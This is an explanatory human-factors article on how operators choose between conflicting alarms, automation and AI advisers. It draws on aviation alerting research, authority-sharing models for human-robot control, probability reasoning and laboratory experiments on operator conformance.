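# When human judgement, automation and AI outputs conflict: how operators decide which signal to follow

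## What does it mean for a signal to carry authority?

Operators of aircraft, ships, power plants, weapons and hospital equipment act in real time on signals such as gauge readings, alarms, software recommendations and instructions from colleagues. These signals usually agree. When they don't, perhaps because a sensor has failed or two systems monitor different hazards, the operator may have only seconds or minutes to decide which to follow. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, know this problem best from aviation and medicine. AI models now add another kind of signal, a recommendation whose basis the operator often cannot check in the time available.

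In a hypothetical case, a high-pressure alarm sounds at three in the morning in the control room of a chemical plant, with an instruction on the screen to shut the process down. On the next screen, an AI adviser trained on the plant's past readings recommends continuing and gives a faulty pressure sensor as the most likely cause. The operator has about two minutes to decide, and she checks the other gauges herself. The temperature has risen slowly and the flow is steady, which would fit either a real rise in pressure or an ordinary night.

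Authority can mean three things here: which source is more likely to be right (reliability), which signal the rules require the operator to follow (precedence), and who or what can move the valves or prevent someone else from moving them (control authority). In this control room, the answers could easily be the adviser, the alarm and the operator, in that order.

### Being right, being obeyed and being in control

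Some made-up numbers show why a plant might give precedence to the less reliable source. Suppose the alarm has sounded 100 times and 90 of those alarms were false. On the same 100 occasions, the adviser correctly told real from false in 95, but its five mistakes all fell among the ten real events. An operator who always followed the adviser would have kept the process running through half of the dangerous events. An operator who always obeyed the alarm would have shut down for all ten, but would also have shut down needlessly 90 times. Which policy is better depends on how much harm a shutdown does compared with an explosion, so it can't be decided from accuracy alone.

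Real plants have precedence rules of this kind. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Shift Routines and Operating Practices* (1998) says, in its section *Response to Indications*, that personnel should believe instrument indications and "treat them as accurate" unless proven otherwise. This rule governs conduct and includes no estimate of how often instruments fail. Anyone who wants to disregard an indication has to prove it wrong. In the invented case, the rule favours shutting down, because a model's opinion that the sensor has probably failed is not proof.

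A newer rule supports the same conclusion, though less directly. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2026), an order for the department's nuclear facilities, requires operators to respond promptly to instrument indications and to use several indications to establish a parameter. It also classes operator aids as "conveniences, not operational requirements". The order has no clause on AI advisers. If a facility treated its adviser as an operator aid, the recommendation to continue could not override a procedure that required a shutdown, however good the adviser's record.

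A rule that ranks instruments above hunches does not help when two instruments disagree. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Command and Control*, a critical account by an advocacy group, describes such a case at the Seabrook nuclear plant in the United States. Workers testing the reactor protection system accidentally fed it a false high-pressure signal, and the system shut the reactor down, as designed. One instrument then showed that a safety limit had been violated and another showed that it had not, and the operators believed the second. The group attributes this to convenience, though that is its own interpretation of their motives. It recommends taking every sign of trouble seriously until solid work shows it to be invalid, which in effect gives precedence to the more alarming instrument.

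The Seabrook shutdown also shows how control authority differs from the other two senses. The protection system could shut down the reactor without human approval, and it did so on a false signal. That power did not depend on the system being right on that occasion. The adviser in the invented case may well be right, but it cannot operate a valve.

Some people's decisions also take precedence over others'. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the on-duty supervisor has full authority to decide how the plant runs in abnormal conditions, and should let nobody overrule that judgement without taking the matter to a higher operational authority. Operators may do some listed jobs without asking, such as pumping specified sumps or adjusting a throttle valve to keep the process stable, but they need the supervisor's specific approval for anything non-routine. In an emergency, however, they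 must do what safety requires and tell the supervisor once the process is stable. Safety comes before production in every situation. The night operator can therefore shut down on her own authority if she judges that there is an emergency, and report it afterwards, but her supervisor decides whether to keep running through an abnormal condition on the adviser's recommendation.

*Toward a Petri Net Based Model to Control Conflicts of Autonomy* divides the matter differently. It describes a system's capability to act alone by its competence, availability and prescription, and treats a conflict as possible in any of the three. Competence is close to reliability, and prescription sounds close to precedence. Availability is useful to include because a source with every right to decide may be busy or out of reach.

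### Advisories, commands and the power to stop a machine

An advisory informs or suggests and leaves the operator free to choose, whereas a command settles what to do and leaves open only how well the operator does it. The adviser's "continue" is an advisory. The alarm's "shut down" is a command if the plant's procedures back it, and otherwise it is a strongly worded advisory. This is one reason operators can honestly disagree about what a message on a screen obliges them to do.

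Aviation complicates the vocabulary. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, uses "alert" in FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) as a generic term for a flight deck indication meant to attract attention. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), its design rule for such alerts on transport aircraft, then sorts them by urgency:

- A warning needs the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response.
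- A caution needs immediate awareness and a later response.
- An advisory needs awareness and may need a later response.

"Advisory" here means the lowest level of urgency, and the word does not indicate whether pilots may decline to act. The "resolution advisory" of an aircraft's collision avoidance system (TCAS), an instruction to climb or descend, is urgent and works as a command despite its name. The levels do not rank reliability either. A condition that triggers a red warning light requires immediate action if it is real, but it is not necessarily more likely to be real than one that triggers an amber light. The FAA separately requires designers to limit false and nuisance alerts at every level.

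"Override" has two meanings. An operator overrides a recommendation just by deciding against it. To override a machine that is already acting, she has to take the controls from it, which requires control authority. The night operator can reject the adviser's recommendation without any equipment. If the plant's engineers had wired the adviser to the feed valve, she would need a working switch to take control of the valve.

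The phrase "human in the loop" covers both arrangements in which a person must approve an action before the machine takes it and arrangements in which the machine acts unless a person stops it. If the person does nothing, because she is dealing with another alarm, is unsure, or has not noticed, the action goes ahead only in the second kind. Neither arrangement is safer in general. A machine that needs approval for an emergency shutdown may wait too long, but most people would want it to wait for approval before restarting the process.

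EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, draws a similar line in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation. At Level 1, the software supports the end user, who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the software can select and carry out actions itself, while the end user keeps full oversight, can override it at any time, and remains accountable. At Level 3, the software has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved at all. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters for the night operator because, beyond it, a plant can run on an AI's decision that no person has approved in advance. EASA is still revising the scheme. Its current wording, in a 2026 paper, includes a Level 0 for software that gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision. EASA (2026) also released a draft, open for comment until August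 of that year, that extends the guidance to operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

### Three grades of control over one resource

In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, Tessier and Dehais (2012) set out a formal account of control authority that they and a colleague had developed for robots working with a remote human operator. They prefer "authority" to "autonomy" because autonomy is a property of the machine alone, and designers who think only about autonomy tend to treat the human as a fallback that never fails.

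Their account takes two agents, X and Y, each of them a person or a machine, and a resource R that either might want to use. X has authority over R, relative to Y, if it can control R at Y's expense. The resource might be a steering wheel or a valve. The authority comes in three grades, from weakest to strongest:

- Access: X can use R to achieve a goal.
- Pre-emptability: X can use R as soon as it needs to, taking it from Y if Y is already in control.
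- Control guarantee: once X controls R, Y cannot take it away.

Authority in this sense is always relative to someone. A shift operator may be able to take control of a valve from the control software but not from her supervisor. Whatever authority X gains over R, Y loses, so if X has the control guarantee, that means Y has lost pre-emptability.

Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, worked out what each pairing of grades implies. They drew the pairings as a Petri net, a diagram in which each circle stands for a state and each transition for an event that moves the system from one state to another. Leaving out the pairings that only swap X and Y, there are four:

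| X's authority | Y's authority | Can X take R from Y? | Can Y take R from X? | Whose control is secure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Pre-emptability | No | Yes | Y's |
| Access | Pre-emptability | No, X must wait | Yes, at any time | Y's only |
| Access | Access | No, X must wait | No, Y must wait | Whoever holds R |
| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Yes, at any time | Yes, at any time | Nobody's |

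The last column shows that a party can have the strongest grade, a control guarantee, simply because the other party is weak. When both have only access, whichever one holds the resource has this guarantee, because the other has no means of taking it.

Two controllers can stall when both have access to a resource but neither can take it until the other releases it. For example, if a plant's AI holds the feed valve and its output is still "continue", an operator who wants to close the valve must wait. Two minutes later the process is still running, though no person has decided that it should. Tessier and Dehais call this state cooperation and do not count it as a potential conflict, which is fair when the partners hand over promptly. The stall appears when there is a deadline and the holder has no reason to release the valve, or when each party believes that the other is in control. The model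 does not describe an operator who has sole control of the valve but cannot decide what to do.

Pre-emptability on both sides means that the operator and the AI can each take control of the valve from the other at any time. If the operator closes it, the software can reopen it and she can close it again, with nothing in the arrangement to end the struggle. Tessier and Dehais call this competition and warn that it can make the system inefficient or even dangerous. They give one of their own experiments as an example, in which a robot with a failing battery headed for base while its operator kept trying to steer it towards a target.

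In principle, giving one side more authority than the other breaks the tie and avoids both a stall and a struggle. An operator who can override Level 2 software, for example, has pre-emptability, while the software has access. But Tessier and Dehais's definition still counts unequal authority as a potential conflict, because the stronger party can stop the weaker from reaching its goal. They exempt only the state in which both parties have access, so neither can take the resource while the other is using it.

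Mercier and colleagues illustrate an uneven state with a robot that is steering itself to a destination when the operator grabs the joystick. Only one of them can steer at a time. The robot has access and the operator has pre-emptability, so she gets control, and the robot's software looks for a new plan that satisfies both destinations. When she then steers too close to an obstacle, the controller raises the robot to pre-emptability and afterwards lowers the operator, so that the robot can take back the steering and restore the safe distance. The order matters because raising the robot first briefly lets each take the steering from the other, while lowering the operator first would briefly let neither do so.

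In that example, a broken safety limit triggers the change. The controller does not estimate whether the robot or the person is more likely to be right, and reliability is not among the three grades. Mercier and colleagues left the criteria for granting or withdrawing authority, which they call meta-authority, to later experiments. Two years later, Tessier and Dehais listed allocating authority "to the most capable agent in the current context" as further work. For the night operator, that would mean knowing within two minutes whether she or the adviser was better able to judge one doubtful pressure reading.

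## Why do working machines contradict each other, and what should an operator conclude?

An operator's pressure alarm and AI adviser can disagree even when both are working as designed. The alarm compares one pressure reading with a fixed limit. The adviser compares the pattern of all the readings with the plant's history, so its recommendation may depend heavily on a steady flow, which the alarm doesn't take into account. How much weight the operator should give each depends partly on why they differ.

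Song's 2002 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems*, uses the word dissonance for when alerting systems give conflicting information. The systems may suggest different levels of threat, different actions, or both. Song and thesis supervisor James Kuchar then published a general model of the problem in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis* (2003). They identify two major causes: the systems follow different logic, or sensor errors give them different information.

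### Two alerts for one gap

Kuchar's *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (1998) had already described how differences in logic arise. Two systems watch for the same hazard using different measurements, such as time to impact and distance. Each alerts when its own measurement crosses a threshold, and which one alerts first depends on how fast the two measurements change.

Song's worked example is in-trail spacing, in which one aircraft follows another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the crew of the following aircraft have two alerts. The distance alert sounds when the gap is below 3 nautical miles. The forecast alert sounds when the gap would fall below 2 miles within two minutes at the current closing speed.

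| Gap now | Closing speed | Gap in two minutes | Distance alert | Forecast alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 30 knots | 4 miles | Silent | Silent |
| 3.5 miles | 60 knots | 1.5 miles | Silent | Sounds |
| 2.8 miles | 0 knots | 2.8 miles | Sounds | Silent |
| 2.5 miles | 60 knots | 0.5 miles | Sounds | Sounds |

In the two middle rows, the alerts contradict each other although every measurement is correct. Changing the thresholds or the look-ahead time would move the disagreement to other gaps and speeds. For example, with a look-ahead time of three minutes instead of two, the forecast alert would already sound at 4.5 miles and 60 knots. The forecast is also based on a constant closing speed. If it were based on the crew being about to slow down, the alert might not sound in the same situation.

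Two instructions can also conflict when they are based on different assumptions about how the crew will respond. Kuchar gives the example of a system whose designers expect pilots to respond to its alert with a climbing turn. If TCAS, the collision avoidance system, also issues an instruction to climb because of other traffic, its calculation is based on a climb without a turn. Pilots who make the climbing turn may therefore not get the vertical separation TCAS calculated, even though both systems called for a climb.

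To study differences in logic, Song and Kuchar derive the conditions under which two systems must disagree. In the invented case, the boundaries of the two alerts cross at a gap of 3 miles and a closing speed of 30 knots. At higher closing speeds, only the forecast alert sounds at some gaps, and at lower speeds, only the distance alert does. With perfect sensors, the gap and closing speed determine whether the alerts disagree.

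Sensor error can make the two systems disagree, with a probability that depends on the true gap. Suppose the true gap is 3.1 miles and the aircraft are closing at 30 knots, so neither system should alert. Both systems know the closing speed exactly, but each measures the gap with its own sensor. The sensors' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 miles. Each system then has about a 16% chance of reading less than 3 miles and alerting, and the chance that exactly one alerts is about 27%. At a true gap of 3.2 miles, the chance that exactly one alerts falls to about 4%.

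Song also compares how much each cause contributes. In the invented case, a simple way to do this is to ask whether the systems would still disagree if their sensors were perfect. At 3.5 miles and 60 knots they would, and sensor error has almost no effect because both readings are five standard deviations from the point where the alerts would change. At 3.1 miles and 30 knots they would agree, so sensor error accounts for every disagreement. Better sensors would therefore resolve the second conflict but not the first. Sensor error can also hide a difference in logic. At 3.1 miles and 60 knots the distance alert should be silent, but it has a 16% chance of sounding by mistake, which would make the two systems appear to the crew to agree.

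### When dissonance becomes dangerous

Some dissonance is harmless. Song calls the states from which the process can lead to disaster the "dangerous dissonance space". To find these states, Song and Kuchar (2003), in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. avoidance and mitigation*, use a hybrid model, which combines continuously changing quantities, such as a gap, with alerts that jump from one level to another. They then work backward from the outcome to be avoided to the states that could lead to it, a method called backward reachability analysis.

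Suppose that a gap below 1 mile counts as a disaster, and that the crew slow down only once both alerts sound, reducing the closing speed by 30 knots every minute. At a closing speed of 60 knots, the forecast alert sounds first, and the crew wait until the distance alert sounds at 3 miles. The aircraft close by one more mile while the crew slow down, leaving a gap of 2 miles. At 120 knots, the crew would need 4 miles to stop closing but have only 3 when the distance alert sounds. Had they acted on the forecast alert at 6 miles, the aircraft would have ended up 2 miles apart. Waiting for both alerts lets the gap fall below 1 mile at closing speeds above about 85 knots.

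The two conflicts look identical on the flight deck, where one alert sounds and the other is silent. The danger comes from the closing speed and the crew's habit of waiting for agreement. Song and Kuchar therefore treat both the control strategy and the alert thresholds as things designers can change.

A conflict can also develop in stages. Kuchar describes the ground proximity warning system (GPWS), which warns pilots about terrain, and an enhanced version (EGPWS) that runs alongside it and uses other sensor information. Designers meant EGPWS to alert first, and pilots learn to expect this, so an EGPWS alert on its own is normal. A GPWS alert will probably follow if the pilots do nothing. But an error in the terrain database could make GPWS alert first, and Kuchar points out that the pilots might then not fully trust the GPWS alert. He was particularly concerned about cases where one system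 raises its hazard level while another lowers it, because the pilot has to decide which trend is correct. A similar conflict can occur when one system alerts just before responsibility passes to another that does not treat the same situation as a threat.

Obeying one alerting system can sometimes create a conflict with another. Song and Kuchar (2003), in *Initial efforts toward identifying aviation alerting system dissonance*, examined TCAS together with a proposed airborne conflict management system. In some geometries, responding to the proposed system's alert could later trigger an undesirable TCAS advisory. A designer who compared the two systems only at the moment of the first alert would miss this. These results come from models, so they show how such conflicts could arise but not how often crews meet them. Kuchar wrote in 1998 that there was little operational experience with overlapping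 systems of this kind.

### A person and a controller disagree about a tank

In research on the process industries, Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, similarly defines human-AI conflict as a difference between the operator and the AI in how they observe, interpret or act on one or more variables. Wen counts any automated system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator as AI, including an ordinary level controller.

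Suppose a controller receives a level of 0.7 metres from its sensor while the operator reads 0.5 metres on a gauge. This is an observation conflict, which Wen measures by subtracting one value from the other. If both have the same value but interpret it differently, they have an interpretation conflict. If one opens a valve while the other closes it, they have an action conflict. An observation conflict typically leads to an interpretation conflict, which then leads to an action conflict. But the sequence can also start with an interpretation conflict, or the operator or controller can cause an action conflict directly. Wen lists sensor faults, cyberattacks, human errors and sabotage as common causes.

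*Assessment of Situation Awareness Conflict Risk between Human and AI* (Wen, Amin and colleagues, 2023) simulated such conflicts in a 1-metre-high tank that separates oil from gas. The oil was supposed to stay at 0.5 metres. The simulated operator read the level from a tube gauge, while a separate pressure transmitter fed the controller. Over 3,000 seconds, the researchers introduced one problem after another and estimated the risk from interpretation conflict, treating a risk below 0.5 as acceptable.

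| Seconds | What was wrong | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Nothing | No conflict |
| 501–1,000 | Small errors in the sensor's measurements | Below 0.5 |
| 1,001–1,500 | Small errors in the operator's measurements | Below 0.5 |
| 1,501–2,000 | A sensor fault and, for ten seconds, an operator reading 0.2 metres too low | Rises sharply |
| 2,001–2,500 | The sensor fault and an error in the controller's logic | Higher still |
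| 2,501–3,000 | The logic error and a misunderstanding by the operator | Fluctuates further |

During the sensor fault, most of the controller's readings were too high, so it lowered a level that had been correct. Both of Song's causes were present, and by the final stage the operator had repaired only the more visible one, the sensor fault. The level kept fluctuating because the logic error remained, but the operator misunderstood this and took a wrong action. Wen and colleagues found that the readings during an interpretation conflict looked much like those from a traditional fault, which suggests that an operator could not have identified the cause from the level alone.

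No people took part in the simulation. A standard control formula stood in for the AI and a simpler one for the operator, and the researchers represented the operator's misunderstanding by changing a setting from 0.2 to 1. The risk scale is also fragile. At second 2,001, the measured distance between the two interpretations was 0.000023 on a scale whose maximum was 0.36, yet the estimated risk was far above the alarm line, largely because of the curve the researchers chose to convert distance into probability. Wen concedes that measuring human interpretation is debatable, since human decision-making is still a black box. The simulation helps show how faults overlap, but it provides no evidence about how real operators respond.

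### What a contradiction says about the hazard

An operator who can't tell why two systems disagree still has to draw some conclusion, and probability theory gives a way to do so. Suppose that in situations like the present one a hazard exists 20% of the time. System A sounds an alarm in 95% of real hazards (its hits) and in 10% of harmless situations (its false alarms). For system B the figures are 90% and 5%. System A is now sounding and system B is silent. Over 1,000 such situations, two systems that err independently of each other would behave as follows:

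| Signals | Hazard present | No hazard | Chance of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 171 | 4 | 98% |
| Only A sounds | 19 | 76 | 20% |
| Only B sounds | 9 | 36 | 20% |
| Both silent | 1 | 684 | 0.1% |

The operator's situation falls in the second row, where 19 of 95 situations are real hazards. The chance of a real hazard is therefore 20%, the same as before either system responded.

The likelihood ratio explains why. It is the probability of a signal when there is a hazard, divided by the probability of the same signal when there is none. For A's alarm it is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. For B's silence it is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. The operator starts with the odds of a hazard, which are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and multiplies them by both ratios. The two ratios multiply to 1, so the odds stay at 0.25. They cancel exactly because of the numbers chosen here, and other hit and false alarm rates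 would raise or lower the odds. The two systems would also contradict each other in 140 of the 1,000 situations even if both were working properly.

The cause of the dissonance matters because silence is evidence against a hazard only if the system would have sounded by now. Suppose the designers meant B to alert later than A, as with the two terrain warning systems. Early on, B might be silent in 90% of real hazards and 95% of harmless situations. The likelihood ratio of that silence is then about 0.95, and the chance of a hazard is 69%. An operator who sees one alarm and one silent system should therefore draw very different conclusions depending on what she knows about B's design.

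The same test applies to her own observations. The temperature and flow that the night operator checked were about as likely with a real rise in pressure as without one, which means their likelihood ratio was close to 1. She used some of her two minutes on the check and learned almost nothing about the pressure.

### Whether to act, ignore the alarm or wait

An operator may be right to act on an alarm even when the chance of a real hazard is only 20%. Suppose that missing a real hazard does 9 units of harm and acting needlessly does 1. If she acts, she has an 80% chance of having done so needlessly, for an average harm of 0.8. If she ignores the alarm, she has a 20% chance of missing a real hazard, for an average harm of 1.8. Acting does less harm on average, so she should act.

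With these costs, acting is cheaper whenever the chance of a hazard is above 10%. The general threshold is the cost of a needless action divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed hazard. In the chemical plant's invented record, about 5% of the disagreements between alarm and adviser (five of 95) involved real events. By the same formula, shutting down is still cheaper there if missing a real event costs more than 18 times as much as a needless shutdown.

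Suppose the operator may also have time for a check that would show for certain whether the hazard is real. If she waits for the result, she will never act needlessly, and she loses only if the hazard is real and becomes unrecoverable in the meantime. If *q* is the chance that the delay makes a real hazard unrecoverable, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 9 × *q*, or 1.8*q*. This is less than the expected loss of 0.8 from acting immediately as long as *q* is below 0.44. If *q* rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 20 seconds, she can wait about 9 seconds, including the time she takes to notice the conflict and decide what to check.

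Real checks are less reliable. If the check gave the right answer only 90% of the time, whether or not there was a hazard, the limit for *q* would fall to 0.33 and the time to under 7 seconds. A check that could not bring the chance of a hazard below 10% would not be worth any delay, because she would act whatever the result.

Winder and Kuchar, in *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, build related reasoning into the alerts themselves. When choosing whether to alert now, their method accounts for later opportunities to decide. Such a system might be silent because there is still time to alert later, which is another reason not to assume that silence means all is well.

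### When two signals are really one

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the systems' errors are independent, meaning that once we know whether there is a hazard, knowing what A did doesn't help predict what B did. A common-cause error breaks this condition because a single fault, such as one in a shared sensor, makes several apparently separate signals wrong together.

Suppose both systems sound an alarm, and the operator cannot tell from the alarms alone whether the systems are independent. If they are, the likelihood ratios of 9.5 for A and 18 for B raise the chance of a hazard from 20% to about 98%. If B only repeats what A does, the chance is about 70%, the same as if A alone had sounded.

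Alarms that partly overlap are probably more common than alarms that simply repeat each other. Suppose each alarm's hit and false alarm rates stay the same, but in 3% of harmless situations a shared sensor fails and sets off both. Of the 800 harmless situations in the table, about 25 would then set off both alarms instead of 4, and the chance of a hazard when both sound would be about 87%.

Wen's measure of observation conflict misses errors that the operator and controller share. It subtracts the operator's reading from the controller's, so if both are 0.2 metres too high, it shows no conflict. In the simulated tank, the operator had a separate gauge. If she had read the level from a screen fed by the controller's transmitter, the sensor fault would have put the same error in both readings. Unlike signals that contradict each other, signals that agree may simply be copies. AI models trained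 on the same data may also share errors.

### The inputs an operator rarely has

The calculation assumes that there are only two options, that acting in time always works, and that a needless action does modest, known harm. In practice, an emergency manoeuvre or a shutdown can create hazards of its own. The calculation also addresses only whether a hazard exists. If one system commands a climb and the other a descent, the operator may be certain of a hazard and still not know which way to go.

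The initial 20% matters most when the signals cancel out, because the operator then has nothing else to go on. If hazards were present in only 5% of such situations, the chance would still be 5% after the contradiction, below the 10% threshold, and ignoring the alarm would do less harm on average. If only one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, an alarm from A alone raises the chance to just under 1%, and acting on it makes sense only if a miss does more than about 105 times as much harm as a needless action. Few operators could say whether the figure for tonight is 20%, 5% or one in 1,000, partly because it depends on which past situations they count as similar.

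Error rates are uncertain too. If A's false alarm rate were 30% instead of 10%, an alarm from A and silence from B would mean an 8% chance of a hazard, which would again reverse the decision. An operator may form a rough idea of the false alarm rate from experience, because each false alarm interrupts her. Hazards that both systems miss are harder to estimate because they produce no alarm, and in the table they occur only once in 1,000 situations. She is often just as unsure how quickly a hazard becomes unrecoverable and whether two systems share a sensor, which may be recorded only in a wiring diagram she has never seen.

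## What do operators do in experiments when automation contradicts them?

In laboratory experiments, participants often reject good advice from automation, and they also accept bad advice. Researchers can tell afterwards whether each participant followed the better signal because they set the hazard rate and the machine's error rates, which the night operator could not know. Most of these experiments use conventional automation, such as collision alarms and inspection aids.

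### Pilots who turned when told to climb

Aircraft approaching parallel runways fly closer together than in any other phase of flight, so a crew has little time to react if the neighbouring aircraft strays. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) studied this situation in a simulator with 18 airline pilots, who averaged 15,200 flight hours. Each pilot flew 36 approaches, and the other aircraft strayed towards them every time. On two-thirds of the approaches, a version of the collision-avoidance system TCAS commanded a climb or a descent. On the rest, the pilots had only a traffic display. They were told to avoid the other aircraft by the safest means possible.

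Pritchett and Hansman counted a pilot as following the command if the aircraft climbed or descended at least as sharply as TCAS assumed, whether or not the pilot also turned. Pilots did not follow the command in about 40% of the approaches that had one. Slow reactions explain only part of this. In 66% of cases, pilots reacted within the five seconds TCAS allows, but only 61% of those reactions matched the command. Pilots who didn't follow the command turned significantly more often than those who did, perhaps because they thought a turn made the climb or descent unnecessary.

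Near misses were more common when pilots did not follow the command. However, the pilots chose when to disobey and may have done so more often in difficult encounters, so disobeying may not have caused the near misses. Even commands that pilots did not follow exactly seem to have helped, since the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other less often than when there was no command. The pilots may also have learned to expect trouble on every approach, since in 17% of approaches they took avoiding action while the other aircraft was still on its normal path.

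The pilots strongly preferred displays that also showed the other aircraft's approach path, but they followed fewer commands and had more near misses when using them. Pritchett and Hansman suggest that showing the path encouraged pilots to judge danger by how far the other aircraft had drifted sideways, and to avoid the aircraft by turning.

Pilots sometimes have good reasons to disregard a command. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) cites a 1993 survey in which pilots reported intentionally not following 24.7% of TCAS commands. Some could see the other aircraft or knew from air traffic control what its pilots intended to do, information that TCAS did not have. The pilots in the simulator had no view outside, so seeing the other aircraft could not have been one of their reasons.

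### Distance on one side, time on the other

Pritchett and Hansman gave 19 participants only the traffic display to find out how people judge danger without an alerting system. Eight were pilots or flight instructors, and 11 were students with no flying experience. The participants pressed a button when they thought the other aircraft was straying towards them, then chose one of six avoidance manoeuvres.

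On average, participants pressed the button when the other aircraft was 1,346 feet to the side, and this distance was similar whether it was closing quickly or slowly. But the time left ranged from 34 seconds before the closest point to 13 seconds after it. The participants therefore seem to have judged by distance, whereas TCAS estimates the time to a collision. The same difference in logic can make two alerting systems disagree.

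A distance criterion is weak because it ignores how fast the gap is closing. A sideways gap of 1,346 feet would last 27 seconds if it shrank by 50 feet a second, but less than seven seconds at the 200 feet a second possible in the fast-closing scenarios. In those scenarios, 42% of the participants' reactions came too late for any of the six manoeuvres to work. Adding the other aircraft's heading and projected position to the display made no noticeable difference. The participants also chose to turn away 91% of the time, with or without a climb, so they would often have disagreed with TCAS about what to do as well as when to do it.

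Pritchett, in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, then tested whether people agree more with an alert when the display shows the reason for it. Each of 45 subjects completed 45 runs at a workstation. Their main task was to keep the wings level in turbulence, and their second was to press a button to show whether the other aircraft's movements called for avoiding action. The alerts used one of two criteria:

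- The boundary criterion triggered when the other aircraft entered a fixed zone between the approach paths, which was close to where people tend to react anyway.
- The probability criterion triggered when the estimated risk of collision became too high, which produces fewer false and late alerts but is harder to picture.

The display showed the zone for one criterion, the zone for the other, or neither. Pritchett called the display and alert consonant when they used the same criterion and dissonant when they used different ones. Some runs had no alerts.

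Subjects reacted an average of about five seconds after an alert. With probability alerts, their reactions were closest to the criterion when the display was consonant and furthest when it was dissonant. Their reactions were much closer when both the alert and the display used the boundary criterion. An on-screen explanation can therefore lead people to follow a better but less intuitive alert more closely, though apparently not as closely as one that matches their own judgement.

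Most subjects reacted after both criteria would have triggered, so the probability display may simply have made them react sooner. They were told to use their best judgement, so the study measured agreement with alerts rather than obedience to them. In an earlier version with 12 participants, none of them airline crew, the same trend appeared for probability alerts, but reactions varied too much for it to be statistically significant. *Designing situation displays to promote conformance to automatic alerts*, a 2001 conference paper on the same task, did report significant effects on both collision detection and agreement with alerts.

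### A robot that turned for home

Pritchett's subjects could see the evidence behind the alert, at least in the consonant runs. *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which most participants never saw why the machine was contradicting them. The 13 participants were French defence staff with experience of operating robots. Each sat in a closed room and used a joystick and video feed to control a real ground robot outdoors. The mission was to find a target and read the short messages on its two sides.

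While the participant was steering the robot close to the target, the experimenters triggered a low-battery event. The battery icon turned orange with a message below it, the control mode flashed twice, and the mission display changed to "Back to base". Whenever the participant released the joystick, the robot started to drive home. All the participants had learned to let it do so and had practised the procedure once.

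Nine of the 13 participants kept steering towards the target. This is an example of perseveration, which means carrying on with a plan after the situation has made it pointless or dangerous. All nine were surprised by the robot's behaviour, but said afterwards that they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes on the screen, and the eye-tracking data supported this.

| During the battery failure | Nine who kept steering | Four who let the robot go |
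|---|---|---|
| Looked at the battery display | None | All four |
| Viewing time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Average number of screen areas viewed | 3.1 | 7.75 |
| Heart rate above resting level | 16.8 beats a minute | 3.2 beats a minute |

After the failure, the nine also moved their gaze between areas less often than before, while the other four did so more often. Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict caused stress and narrowed attention. They considered whether the visual demands of steering had narrowed attention instead, but thought stress was the more likely cause, because steering had not become more visually demanding when the battery failed, but the heart rates of the nine had risen.

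The result shows that trained people can miss such a conflict, but 13 participants are too few to estimate precisely how often they would. If the participants were a random sample of similar operators, a 95% confidence interval for the share who would keep steering would run from about 39% to 91%. The experiment also had no control group that searched for the target without a battery failure, so it is hard to separate the effects of the conflict from those of steering for longer as the mission neared its end. The nine participants' heart rates were already rising before the failure.

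The comparison between the two groups is even weaker. The four who let the robot go no longer had to steer it, so they had less reason to watch the video and more time to look around. Their calm may have resulted from their decision rather than caused it. They had also looked at more of the screen earlier in the mission and had lower heart rates during the search, which may mean that some people are less prone to perseveration. Dehais and colleagues did not run statistical tests on a group of four. They suggest briefly removing the video from the screen to redirect the operator's attention, since people who miss one alarm may well miss another.

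The nine knew only that the robot kept driving away, and they treated this as something to correct rather than as a sign that there might be a reason for it. They did not really weigh the battery warning against the mission before choosing the mission.

### Too little use of a good aid, too much of a bad one

A common explanation for why people ignore a good machine is that they compare their trust in it with their confidence in themselves and follow whichever is higher. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested this with 80 students acting as quality inspectors, who used the lengths of bars on a screen to decide whether to pass or reject each product. Half the products were faulty.

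The students first worked alone, then with an aid that recommended "pass" or "sort out". For half of them, the aid was right 90% of the time, which was better than they managed alone. For the others, it was right 70% of the time, which was worse. Within each group, half the students found out after every decision whether they had been right.

Wiczorek and Meyer measured performance by sensitivity, which is how well a person or aid distinguishes good products from faulty ones. The table shows their results as approximate percentages of correct decisions, assuming both kinds of error are equally common.

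| Aid | Aid alone | Students alone | Together, without feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the students | 90% | 81% | 84% | 89% |
| Worse than the students | 70% | 81% | 79% | 79% |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students working alone, though they would have done better by always copying the aid. Students with the worse aid did significantly worse than if they had ignored it, and feedback did not help them.

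The comparison of trust and self-confidence doesn't explain these results well. On a five-point scale, students rated their trust in the worse aid at 2.5 and their confidence in their own decisions at 3.5, yet they still followed some of its advice. Trust measured after training was weakly related to how much they later relied on "pass" recommendations, but self-confidence was not related to their use of the aid. Feedback made students follow the aids more without significantly changing their trust.

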